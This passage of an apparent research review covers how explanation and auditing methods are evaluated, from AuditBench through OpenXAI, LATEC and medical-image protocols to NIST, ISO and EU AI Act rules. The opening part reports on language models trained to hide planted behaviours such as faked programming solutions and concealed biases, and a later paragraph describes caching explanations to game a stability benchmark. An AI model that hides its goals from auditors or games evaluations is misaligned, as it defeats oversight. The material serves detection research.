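The investigator could always chat with the model, and in each test it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

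| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
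| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first row shows the investigator's success rate without any tool, a baseline that the image benchmark lacks. Without this baseline, a tool with a success rate of 31% might look moderately useful, even though the investigator did better without the tool. Petri's reports helped with some behaviours. The investigator identified models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the reports, compared with 17 without them. But it focused so much on the reports that it missed behaviours it would normally have found. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the reports, compared with 60 without them.

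The honesty tool's failure was more worrying because it often led models to report faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. An investigator who believes these false reports would be better off without the tool.

The tools that explain a model's internal calculations had mixed results. One is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the internal values into features that people can label. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the helper techniques, which need no access to the internals, succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

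In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in the model that faked its programming solutions. The clue was correct, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and never looked for faked solutions. An explanation can therefore be accurate and relevant but still not usable. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, which is a good reason to measure success on the whole task rather than the quality of the clues.

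The success rates are generous because the investigator gets ten guesses, with no penalty for the nine or ten that are wrong. A company that received such a list would still have to work out which guess was right. A stricter test would include models with no planted behaviour and report how often the investigator wrongly claims to have found one.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A planted fault gives researchers a known answer, but only for a fault they thought of. Casper and colleagues also warn that a planted trojan may be much easier to find than a real bug, because networks tend to learn it as an unusually strong link between trigger and output. The most realistic of the 12 trojans are those triggered by ordinary objects, since the network would learn a similar link by itself if, for example, forks often appeared in pictures of food. Those triggers worked in 31% to 43% of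 images, compared with 82% or more for the patches and styles.

Training a language model on a single behaviour may also leave traces that a gradually acquired fault would not. Sheshadri and colleagues show how much the method of planting a fault matters. They trained half of the models on conversations that display the behaviour and half on fictional documents that describe it. They also used two methods to suppress confessions. One only trained models to imitate discreet replies, while the tougher one also penalised confessions.

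Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models with documents and the milder method, and 22.2% on models with conversations and the tougher method. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the tougher method. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

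The best tool, which asks the model to continue raw text, succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easier models, probably because those models had learned from documents and tended to reproduce them. Anyone using a benchmark with only such models would have strongly favored the tool for a reason unrelated to natural faults.

Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. Most models with natural faults haven't been trained to hide them, so a tool that fails on the hardest of these language models might still help a bank detect that its loan model relies too heavily on postcodes. For adversarial settings, though, the harder models seem to be a better test, because a supplier who wants to hide a fault can use the same training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly recommend testing tools on faults planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which way produces faults most like real ones.

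### Can AI investigators stand in for people?

The main reasons to use AI investigators are practical. Hiring 896 human teams to test every tool would be infeasible, and an AI investigator starts each run with no memory of the last. AI investigators may also be the right test subjects, because companies increasingly use AI agents to audit new models before release. For those companies, an AI investigator's success rate directly measures a tool's usability.

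AuditBench is weaker evidence about human investigators, because it includes none. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-continuation tool, the AI investigator never used it, which is why the versions with a helper model did so much better. A human engineer might have tried every tool. People might also be quicker or slower to doubt a false confession. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between good clues and successful audits to narrow as AI agents improve, so newer agents may change the ranking of tools.

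For the image benchmark, Casper and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to people and to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People did better and more consistently. CLIP is far weaker than current models, so we can't infer much from this result about what an AI investigator could do now. The comparison is worth repeating, because if people and AI investigators ranked a dozen tools in the same order, researchers could use AI for the early rounds of testing and save people for the final ones.

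Human participants are harder to replace in experiments on persuasion. Fan and colleagues had a language model rate how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and dropped the lowest-scoring ones before the study began. That was a reasonable way to choose the material, but they needed the 205 participants to show that people distrust false explanations of easy questions and accept false explanations of hard ones.

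## Public benchmarks for comparing explanation methods

To compare many explanation methods, researchers usually rely on automatic measures rather than experiments with people. But if every research group picks its own data, models and settings, nobody can compare the results. Public benchmarks standardize these choices to varying degrees. OpenXAI supplies data, trained models, measures and settings, while Quantus supplies code for the measures and leaves nearly everything else to the user.

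### OpenXAI's datasets and leaderboards

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for data in tables, such as loan applications. The first version had five real datasets, three about credit, one about incomes and one about defendants released on bail. A later version added two medical datasets. Each dataset comes with a trained logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and turns the total into a probability, and a trained neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The benchmark compares LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods with a control that assigns random scores.

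The choices a benchmark fixes can still be poor. On the German credit dataset, the logistic regression classifies 64.0% of applicants correctly and the neural network 61.5%. Around 70% of the applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be more accurate than using either model. The Quantus user guidelines tell evaluators to make sure a model is well trained before evaluating its explanations. A ranking of explanation methods on these two models may not hold for a model that a bank would use.

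The first version of OpenXAI lists 22 measures and later versions list 11, but the difference seems to come mainly from how the measures are counted. Six of the 11 compare an explanation with a known correct one. Two, the prediction gaps, measure how much the prediction changes when noise is added to important or unimportant features. The last three measure how much an explanation changes relative to a small change in the input, the network's internal values or the output. The first version also counts 11 comparisons of these same scores between groups, such as men and women, which check whether explanations are equally good for both.

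The table compares five methods and the random control on the synthetic dataset with the neural network. Higher prediction gaps and lower instability scores are better.

| Method | Prediction gap on important features | Instability relative to the input (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.117 | 21.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.116 | 31.27 |
| Gradients | 0.116 | 5.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.109 | 5.21 |
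| SHAP | 0.092 | 10.55 |
| Random scores | 0.053 | 11.58 |

SmoothGrad is almost the best method by the first measure but by far the worst by the second, worse even than random scores. A single test input may account for much of the poor second result. Agarwal and colleagues report a standard error of 1.00 for SmoothGrad's instability, as one would expect on a logarithmic scale if one of the 1,000 test inputs accounted for nearly the whole average. On the German credit data, the standard error is only 0.06, and SmoothGrad's instability is 11.57, slightly better than that of random scores (12.84) but far worse than that of plain Gradients (3.18).

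The test also seems to confuse an explanation's sensitivity to small input changes with its variation between runs. It changes the input by only about 0.00001, so a completely different explanation gives a ratio of explanation change to input change of roughly 100,000, whose natural logarithm is 11.5. SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP all use random sampling, and they score close to 11.5 on most of the datasets. Gradients uses no sampling and scores much lower. The high scores may therefore come from run-to-run variation rather than from the change in input.

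Each dataset in the first version of OpenXAI has a public leaderboard. Anyone can submit an explanation method with its code and scores, and the OpenXAI team checks both before adding it. Visitors can sort the leaderboard by any measure, which leaves room for selective reporting. For example, the developer of SmoothGrad could accurately cite its high faithfulness scores, while a rival could accurately cite its poor stability scores.

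Scores also depend on the version. In the first version's leaderboard for logistic regression on the German credit data, the prediction gap on important features was 0.202 for SmoothGrad, 0.156 for LIME and 0.148 for Integrated Gradients. In the later version, all three score 0.026. Citations of a leaderboard rank should therefore include the version.

### When the known answer is wrong

Synthetic data may not solve the problem of missing ground truth. The researchers who create the data decide which features determine the label, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model, which may have learned to use different features.

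Suppose researchers invent loan applicants who default only because of high debts or low income. In the data, applicants with high debts also tend to have many credit cards, and those with low incomes tend to live in small flats. A model could predict default accurately from the number of cards and the size of the flat alone. If a benchmark tests explanations against the causes of default, an explanation that correctly named the two features the model used would fail, and a false one that named debts and income would pass. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem with four abstract features and credit Faber and colleagues with demonstrating it.

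The Quantus guidelines discuss a related case, where a model uses only one of two highly correlated features. After retraining, the model may use the other, and a faithful explanation will change too. Someone who wants to learn about the data might call the explanation method unstable, even though its explanations of the model were correct both times.

OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, SynthGauss, avoids correlated features. Its default settings produce 20 independent features and ten clusters of points that lie far apart. Each cluster $k$ has a list of weights $w_k$, drawn at random between −1 and 1, and a mask $m_k$ of ones and zeros that switches on about a quarter of the features. The label of a point $x$ in that cluster depends on

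$$(m_k\odot w_k)^\top x ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask is the correct explanation for every point in the cluster. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the most accurate possible model must use the same features in the same order of importance, since otherwise another model that did so would be more accurate.

That argument applies only to the most accurate possible model. The benchmark's neural network classifies 90.3% of the synthetic data correctly, and its logistic regression 81.8%. The logistic regression can't match the ground truth because it uses one set of weights for all inputs, while each of the ten clusters has its own.

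Even a perfect model may depend on a feature that the mask leaves out. The first cluster is centred at 6 on feature 1 and 0 on every other feature, so feature 1 identifies points in that cluster. Suppose the mask leaves out feature 1. A gradient method measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it will rightly give the feature a score of about zero. A method that compares the input with a baseline of zero may rightly give it a high score, because setting the feature to zero moves the point out of the cluster to a region where a different rule applies. The benchmark would mark the second explanation wrong.

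The published results for agreement with ground truth use a simpler standard, the weights of the logistic regression itself. This guarantees that the reference describes the model, but it also favours some methods. If $\sigma$ is the curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability, the gradient for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\sigma(w^\top x)=\sigma'(w^\top x)\,w_i .$$

The factor in front of $w_i$ is the same for every feature, so gradients always rank the features in the same order as the weights. As a result, gradients, SmoothGrad and the benchmark's version of Integrated Gradients, which leaves out the usual multiplication by the input, get perfect scores in the later version.

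SHAP does much worse, though how much worse depends on the data. Its overlap with the top features is 0.172 on German credit, where random scores get 0.129, and 0.544 on the synthetic data, where random scores get 0.155. But SHAP measures something different from the weights. Suppose debts have a weight of 2 and missed payments a weight of 1, and an applicant is 0.1 above average on debts and 0.5 above average on missed payments. Ranking by weight puts debts first. SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average, which gives 0.2 for debts and 0.5 for missed payments, so it puts missed payments first. SHAP's ranking is arguably better for an applicant who wants to know why this application failed.

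### Quantus and its six families

The Quantus library leaves much more to its users, who bring their own model, data and explanations and choose the settings of each test. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) sorted the library's measures into six families. The paper listed 27 measures, while none of the three other libraries it examined had more than two. By October 2026, the list had grown to 37.

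| Family | Question | Measures in 2022 | Measures in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do features with higher scores affect the output more? | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Do explanations stay similar after slight changes to the input? | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Do the high scores fall on the object or region of interest? | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Does the explanation rely on few features? | 3 | 3 |
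| Randomisation | Does the explanation change when the evaluator scrambles the model or asks about another class? | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Does the explanation obey rules such as adding up to the change in output? | 3 | 3 |

The Quantus guidelines warn against judging an explanation method by a single measure. Different families of measures test different properties, and some depend on what people expect to see. For example, a localisation measure gives a low score to a faithful heatmap if the model used the background instead of the object.

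A library's version of a measure may differ from the one used in an earlier paper. The Quantus developers caution that the measures' inventors have not verified the library's code and that differences are likely. Published papers often omit the source code or settings, and sometimes even the mathematical definition, so the developers had to fill the gaps with their own interpretation. Still, two groups that use the same release and settings are running the same test, even if it differs from the original.

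Quantus was still available in October 2026, but its development had slowed. The current release on its download page was version 0.6.0, which dates from about July 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. Good First Issue's directory entry for the project, *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus*, shows 58 open issues and a last code change on 21 July 2025. Version 0.6.0 added the first support for text classifiers from Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models. This lets users score the words of a text, but Quantus has no measure for the reasons that a language model writes out.

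### LATEC and 18 studies that disagree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, a comparison of 17 explanation methods on photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which record an object as a set of points in space. They used three datasets and three kinds of network for each kind of data, and scored the explanations with 11 measures of faithfulness, six of robustness and three of complexity. Not every method works with every network, so there are 7,560 combinations of method, dataset, network and measure. They published 378,000 scores, 50 for each combination.

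Klein and colleagues began with a table of 18 earlier studies, all on images. Most of the table is empty because each study tested only a few methods, usually with one or two measures for each property. Studies that overlap sometimes contradict each other, and GradCAM, for instance, did well in some and badly in others. Their own results suggest that such contradictions can arise without any study being wrong, because GradCAM's heatmaps were about average for faithfulness on images and much worse on volumes, and their quality also varied with the network.

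Earlier studies often normalised the scores of several measures and then averaged them. Some measures have no upper limit, so one extreme value can dominate the average even after normalisation, as it probably did for SmoothGrad in OpenXAI. For each measure, Klein and colleagues instead take a method's median score on each dataset and network, average the medians, and rank the methods. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the measures. A large standard deviation means that the measures disagree about that method.

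The warning matters most for methods that use attention, the part of a transformer network that determines how strongly parts of the input influence each other. On images, the LRP Attention method had the following ranks out of 17.

| Measure of faithfulness | Rank |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, region perturbation, ROAD | 1 |
| Insertion | 4 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 5 |
| Deletion, infidelity | 6 |
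| Monotonicity | 10 |
| Faithfulness correlation, IROF | 16 |
| Sufficiency | 17 |

The method's average rank of 7.5 is a poor guide to its rank on any one measure. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, so they varied more across measures than chance alone would suggest. The method ranked best on ROAD and worst on sufficiency.

Klein and colleagues also tested, for every method, whether the measures agreed more closely than random rankings would. On images, they did in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including DeepLIFT. The faithfulness measures agreed about Kernel SHAP mainly because most of them ranked it near the bottom, so agreement alone does not mean that a method performed well.

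### What LATEC found

The overall recommendation is to start with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Klein and colleagues say it consistently ranks among the best for faithfulness and robustness. None of the 18 earlier studies had tested it. But the evidence is weaker for point clouds, where its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. It also ranked last on all three complexity measures for images.

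The methods' rankings depended more on the kind of data than on the dataset or network. LIME had the worst average rank for faithfulness on images (14.7 out of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14). Within one kind of data, the rankings usually changed little between datasets or networks, with GradCAM and LRP among the exceptions. The methods based on Shapley values also performed very differently from each other, so a good result for one version of SHAP is little evidence that another version will do well.

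Some of LATEC's results contradict earlier work. Hooker and colleagues had found that combining many noisy copies of an explanation could greatly improve it on their retraining test. In LATEC, two such methods, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness, although SmoothGrad made the heatmaps simpler.

The complexity measures are the weakest part, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. All three treat every pixel separately and give better scores to explanations that use few pixels. LRP, which scatters its scores over a small number of pixels, ranked first on images. GradCAM, which marks one or two smooth patches that most people would find easier to read, scored as more complex. Klein and colleagues recommend either developing new measures or returning to careful studies with people.

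The averages can also depend on measures that add no information. On the volumes, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, mostly in the order in which the results table lists them. Three different tests are unlikely to agree completely, so the scores may have been tied or missing. LRP Attention has a better average faithfulness rank than Expected Gradients when these three measures are included (6.2 against 7.0), but Expected Gradients is well ahead when they are left out (5.5 against 8.1). LATEC's scores are public, so other researchers can investigate such problems and recalculate the averages.

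Klein and colleagues tuned the settings of the explanation methods by looking at the heatmaps, to avoid favouring any of the measures. This works, but it brings plausibility back into the comparison, because it favours settings that produce heatmaps people like. The five leading methods performed largely the same when tested with other settings.

### Compare-xAI and BEExAI

Compare-xAI, from 2022, replaces long tables of scores with small tests that a method passes or fails. Each test uses a simple case in which the right answer is clear in advance. For example, if a model only adds two features that behave identically, an explanation should give them equal credit. The five categories of tests are fidelity, fragility, stability, simplicity and stress. Unlike an average rank, a failed test is easy to understand and points to a specific fault. But passing shows only that a method can handle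 simple cases, and a total score can hide an important failure. A method that failed only the test about attacks, out of ten, would still score 90%.

BEExAI, from 2024, is closer to OpenXAI. It runs established measures on tabular data, for models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, and models that predict a class. Most of these measures also appear in other libraries, and they have the same weaknesses here.

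### Attackers and participants

An explanation method could do well on almost all of these tests and still be easy to manipulate.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Deliberate attack | Attacker who adapts to the test | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Data, models, measures, settings | New explanation methods, which measure to sort by | No | No | No |
| Quantus | Code for the measures | Data, model, explanations, settings | Only if the user supplies one | No | No |
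| LATEC | Data, networks, measures, way of combining ranks | How much weight to give each property | No | No | No |
| Compare-xAI | Tests and correct answers | New explanation methods | Yes, a published one | No | No |
| BEExAI | Measures and procedure | Data, model, explanation method | No | No | No |

The robustness measures in OpenXAI, Quantus and LATEC use small, mostly random changes to the input, which can do far less damage than changes found by a deliberate search. MetaQuantus uses the term "adversaries" for disruptive changes that a measure should detect, so it tests the measure rather than the explanation. Compare-xAI uses a known attack that hides a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. The attack exploits the altered inputs that those methods generate, so a method that works differently could pass the test and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

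An attacker who knows the test could also target the benchmark. OpenXAI's data and models are public, which helps reproducibility but also lets a dishonest developer store one good explanation for each test input. The program would return the stored explanation whenever an input was within, say, 0.001 of a test input, and would run an unstable method on everything else. Since the stability test moves each input by only about 0.00001, the explanations would never change and the score would be perfect. The OpenXAI team would get the same result when it ran the code, and would have to read the code to discover the trick. Keeping the test inputs secret would prevent this particular trick.

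OpenXAI deliberately involves no participants, because Agarwal and colleagues set out to measure the reliability of explanations, not whether people understand them. This limits what a bank can learn from a high rank. Seth and Sankarapu recommend benchmarks for particular sectors, such as finance and healthcare, that reflect what users and regulators there need. OpenXAI has the credit data for a finance benchmark, but none of its measures tests whether an explanation would help a refused applicant find an error or would meet the rules on adverse action notices.

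For language models, AuditBench is the closest to a shared adversarial benchmark, since its developers trained the models not to confess to their hidden behaviours. It has no human participants, and it lacks an adaptive attacker because nobody retrained the models to defeat the particular tools under test. It measures whether a tool helps uncover a hidden behaviour, so a tool could succeed with clues that are useful but not faithful. Zaman and Srivastava's pairs of edited models do test faithfulness, but they involve no attempt to hide anything.

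## Proposals for a common protocol, and what standards and laws require

Benchmarks let researchers compare explanation methods, but people who approve systems also need to know what counts as good enough. Two recent proposals set out a fixed procedure for checking this. The first tests explanations of tabular data and combines the results into a single score, while the second tests explanations of medical images and keeps the results separate.

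### The Trust Score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) designed the audit in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* after they used SHAP and LIME to study food security in Madagascar and found that explanations of nearly identical inputs often differed.

To measure robustness, the auditor adds random noise to an input $x$, explains it again, and scales the feature scores in both explanations to add up to 1. After $N$ such trials, the robustness is

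$$R(x)=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{JS}\bigl(\tilde E(x)\,\|\,\tilde E(x+\delta_i)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde E$ is a scaled explanation and $\delta_i$ is the noise in trial $i$. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two lists of shares $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

$$D_{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac12\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\frac12\sum_j Q_j\log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j},$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. Suppose an explanation of a refused loan gives debts a share of 0.80 and the postcode 0.20, and a little noise swaps the two. The divergence is 0.28, so the robustness is 0.72. That looks respectable, even though the main reason for the refusal has changed completely. The formula also needs scores that aren't negative, so the audit presumably ignores minus signs. If so, a feature that switches from supporting a prediction to opposing it counts as unchanged.

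Fidelity, the paper's name for faithfulness, comes from a deletion test. The auditor replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with their average values, which gives the altered input $x_{\setminus F_k}$, and computes

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average over several values of $k$ is the fidelity $F(x)$, and the Trust Score is

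$$T(x)=\alpha R(x)+\beta F(x),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

Both weights are 0.5 unless the auditor changes them.

Ralinirina and colleagues tried the audit on 253 official records from Madagascar's 23 regions, each with 83 features such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. They trained a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network on 208 of the records to predict one of four levels of chronic malnutrition. The mildest level had only three records. They also trained a regularised version of each model, which can't fit the training data as closely. The audit covered 30 of the other 45 records, with ten noisy copies of each. These are the results for the original models.

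| Model | Explanation method | Robustness | Fidelity, 3 features removed | Fidelity, 82 removed | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.757 | 0.850 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.658 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.694 | 0.839 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
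| Neural network | LIME | 0.738 | 0.984 | 0.734 | 0.812 |

All three models separated the malnutrition levels almost perfectly, and Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that good predictions don't guarantee trustworthy explanations. They report that regularisation raised the Trust Score for all six pairs of model and method, to a maximum of 0.871.

### A formula that works backwards

The fidelity formula gives low scores to explanations that identify important features, because when removing those features changes the prediction a lot, the fraction is large and $F_k$ is small. Ralinirina and colleagues say that a fidelity near 1 means removal noticeably shifts the prediction, but their results follow the formula. On the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 1.6%, compared with about 16% for SHAP's top three. SHAP's top features therefore mattered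 more to the prediction, yet LIME got the higher Trust Score.

Replacing $F$ with $1-F$ in the published results reverses that order, to 0.47 for SHAP and 0.43 for LIME. It also removes the benefit of regularisation, since none of the six pairs improves noticeably and three get worse.

Empty explanations can inflate the robustness score. For some records, SHAP gave every feature of the XGBoost model a score of zero. Scores of zero can't be rescaled to add up to 1, so the audit first adds a tiny amount to each. Any two empty explanations then become identical, with equal shares for every feature, and get a perfect robustness of 1. This may have contributed to XGBoost with SHAP having the highest robustness in the table. An auditor who saw only the Trust Score of 0.799 would not know that some explanations were empty, although Ralinirina and colleagues say the framework detects explanations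 that have become uninformative.

The audit also treats XGBoost's constant fidelity of about 0.62 as a failure of the measure, caused by an overconfident model. Another possibility is that the model relies on very few features and both methods rank them in the top three. Removing another 79 features would then change nothing, and the constant fidelity would be a sign that the methods had succeeded. Removing three random features would help distinguish between these possibilities, but the audit has no such control.

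The only disturbance in the audit is random noise, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker. Ralinirina and colleagues also point out that a drought doesn't look like random noise in the rainfall figures. The paper sets no pass mark, although its subtitle mentions "trust certification".

### One average or several minimums

Even with a corrected formula, an average can hide a failure. The three explanation methods below are invented, and fidelity is defined so that higher scores are better.

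| Method | Robustness | Fidelity | Average | Minimum of 0.60 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints "existing debts" for everyone | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.73 | Fails |
| Accurate but unstable | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.72 | Fails |
| Fairly good at both | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | Passes |

The only method without a serious weakness has the lowest average. Changing the weights wouldn't rank it first, because the constant explanation ranks first whenever robustness has a weight of 0.50 or more, and the unstable one ranks first whenever the weight is 0.49 or less.

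Minimum scores reveal the failures, but somebody has to justify setting the minimum at 0.60. That number means little without the test settings, since halving the noise would make every method look more robust. Applying the minimum to the average across all applicants can also hide failures. An average robustness of 0.70 might mean that 70% of applicants got perfectly stable explanations and 30% got explanations that changed entirely. A stricter rule would limit the share of applicants whose explanations score below the minimum.

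### A protocol for medical images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, tests heatmaps under both ordinary image corruption and deliberate manipulation. The tests covered skin lesion pictures, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using four convolutional networks, four transformers and ten explanation methods. The ordinary corruptions were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, all of which occur in real medical images. The attack lowered the heatmap scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. It had to keep the diagnosis the same and could change each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

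They compared the heatmaps before and after each change with three measures. Two are straight-line distance and the structural similarity index. The third, convolution density agreement, is new. It averages each pixel's score with those of its eight neighbours, scales the scores to add up to 1, and computes

$$\rho=1-D_{JS}(D_a\,\|\,D_b)$$

for the resulting heatmaps $D_a$ and $D_b$. The averaging makes the measure more tolerant of small shifts. If a heatmap consists of one bright pixel that moves one place to the right, the agreement would be 0 without averaging but is 2/3 with it. A move of three places still gives 0, though, which is strict for images 224 pixels wide.

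The table compares two methods on skin images with one network, ResNet50. Higher agreement and similarity are better, and so is a lower distance.

| Change to the image | GradCAM++: agreement / similarity / distance | SmoothGrad: agreement / similarity / distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 0.62 / 0.53 / 50.1 | 0.78 / 0.62 / 9.5 |
| Lower contrast | 0.94 / 0.95 / 9.3 | 0.77 / 0.62 / 9.5 |
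| JPEG compression | 0.83 / 0.78 / 25.9 | 0.77 / 0.61 / 9.6 |
| Speckle noise | 0.83 / 0.78 / 25.3 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 9.6 |

Under attack, SmoothGrad is better by all three measures. With JPEG compression or speckle noise, GradCAM++ is better by two measures and much worse by the third, probably because it marks large areas and the distance sums differences over the whole image. The measures also give conflicting results for the Gradients method. Repetto and colleagues rank it among the four most robust methods for convolutional networks under attack, partly because of its high agreement, but in their conclusion they describe it as consistently more vulnerable.

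SmoothGrad's results are nearly the same in every row, which is odd for changes as different as a deliberate attack and lower contrast. As in OpenXAI, much of the difference between explanations may come from SmoothGrad's random noise. Explaining the same unaltered image twice would show how much, but the protocol doesn't include this.

For transformers, the better method depended on whether the change came from an attack or from ordinary corruption. Measured by agreement, AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers) beat the gradient-based LibraGrad in 11 of 12 tests under attack, while LibraGrad won all 12 tests with ordinary corruption on skin images. A hospital worried about tampering would choose a different method from one worried about poor image quality, so a protocol that included only one kind of change would mislead one of them.

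The protocol doesn't require ordinary corruptions to preserve the model's diagnosis. JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin images from 91% to 77%, so some heatmaps probably changed because the prediction changed, as faithful heatmaps should. The protocol doesn't test faithfulness or include human participants.

Neither proposal tests for a dishonest supplier. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a review of more than 70 publications by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, describes how explanations can also help people attack the model, a danger that measures of explanation quality ignore. An explanation that correctly shows which features trigger a malware alarm also shows a criminal what to change, so a more faithful explanation could be more useful to an attacker. Some explanations also make it easier to extract private data.

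### NIST and ISO/IEC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. According to these principles, an explainable system should

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation),
- make them understandable to the people they are for (meaningful),
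- reflect correctly how it produced the output (explanation accuracy), and
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

The second and third principles correspond roughly to usability and faithfulness. The fourth concerns when a system should decline to answer. For example, a system that identifies birds should report that it can't find a bird when given a picture of an apple. A deletion test might be easier to interpret on such a system, because it would flag altered inputs that it could not judge reliably.

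Phillips and colleagues survey many measures, including forward simulation and deletion tests, but their principles don't require any of them. The report leaves the choice of accuracy measure open because experts and lay users need different levels of detail. It describes several attacks, including fairwashing, but doesn't require tests against them, and it sets no thresholds.

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published TS 6254, a technical specification intended as guidance on methods that can help people comply with rules on explanations (ISO/IEC, 2025). The March 2025 draft includes a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, and an annex on concerns such as excessive persuasion, security and privacy.

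The definitions in TS 6254 allow an explanation to be unfaithful. An explanation may express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose the decision. A justification makes no assumption about which causes affected the decision. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, an explanation that mentions only the applicant's debts could count as a justification, provided the debts would have been enough for a refusal. Anyone who says that a system follows TS 6254 should therefore specify which of the two its explanations express.

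The draft also defines behavioural accuracy, which concerns how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions, but it gives no formula or threshold. A surrogate could do well on this even if its reasons were wrong, like the one that matched 96% of a bank's decisions but wrongly gave debts as the reason.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", as quoted in RGPD's *Article 13*. A guide for engineers, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explanation techniques as a way to comply, but Article 13 of the Act doesn't name a measure of explanation quality.

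Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

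The article doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be accurate, unlike the US rules on adverse action notices. One could argue that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but a bank could argue that "meaningful" only means understandable. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC argues for a more demanding interpretation, in which the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This would favour explanations that help an applicant find an error, and researchers could test with people whether an explanation does that.

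A 2026 amendment postponed Article 13, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Article 86*. That date appears unchanged, because the amendment postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank might argue that applicants can't use the Article 86 right until December 2027.

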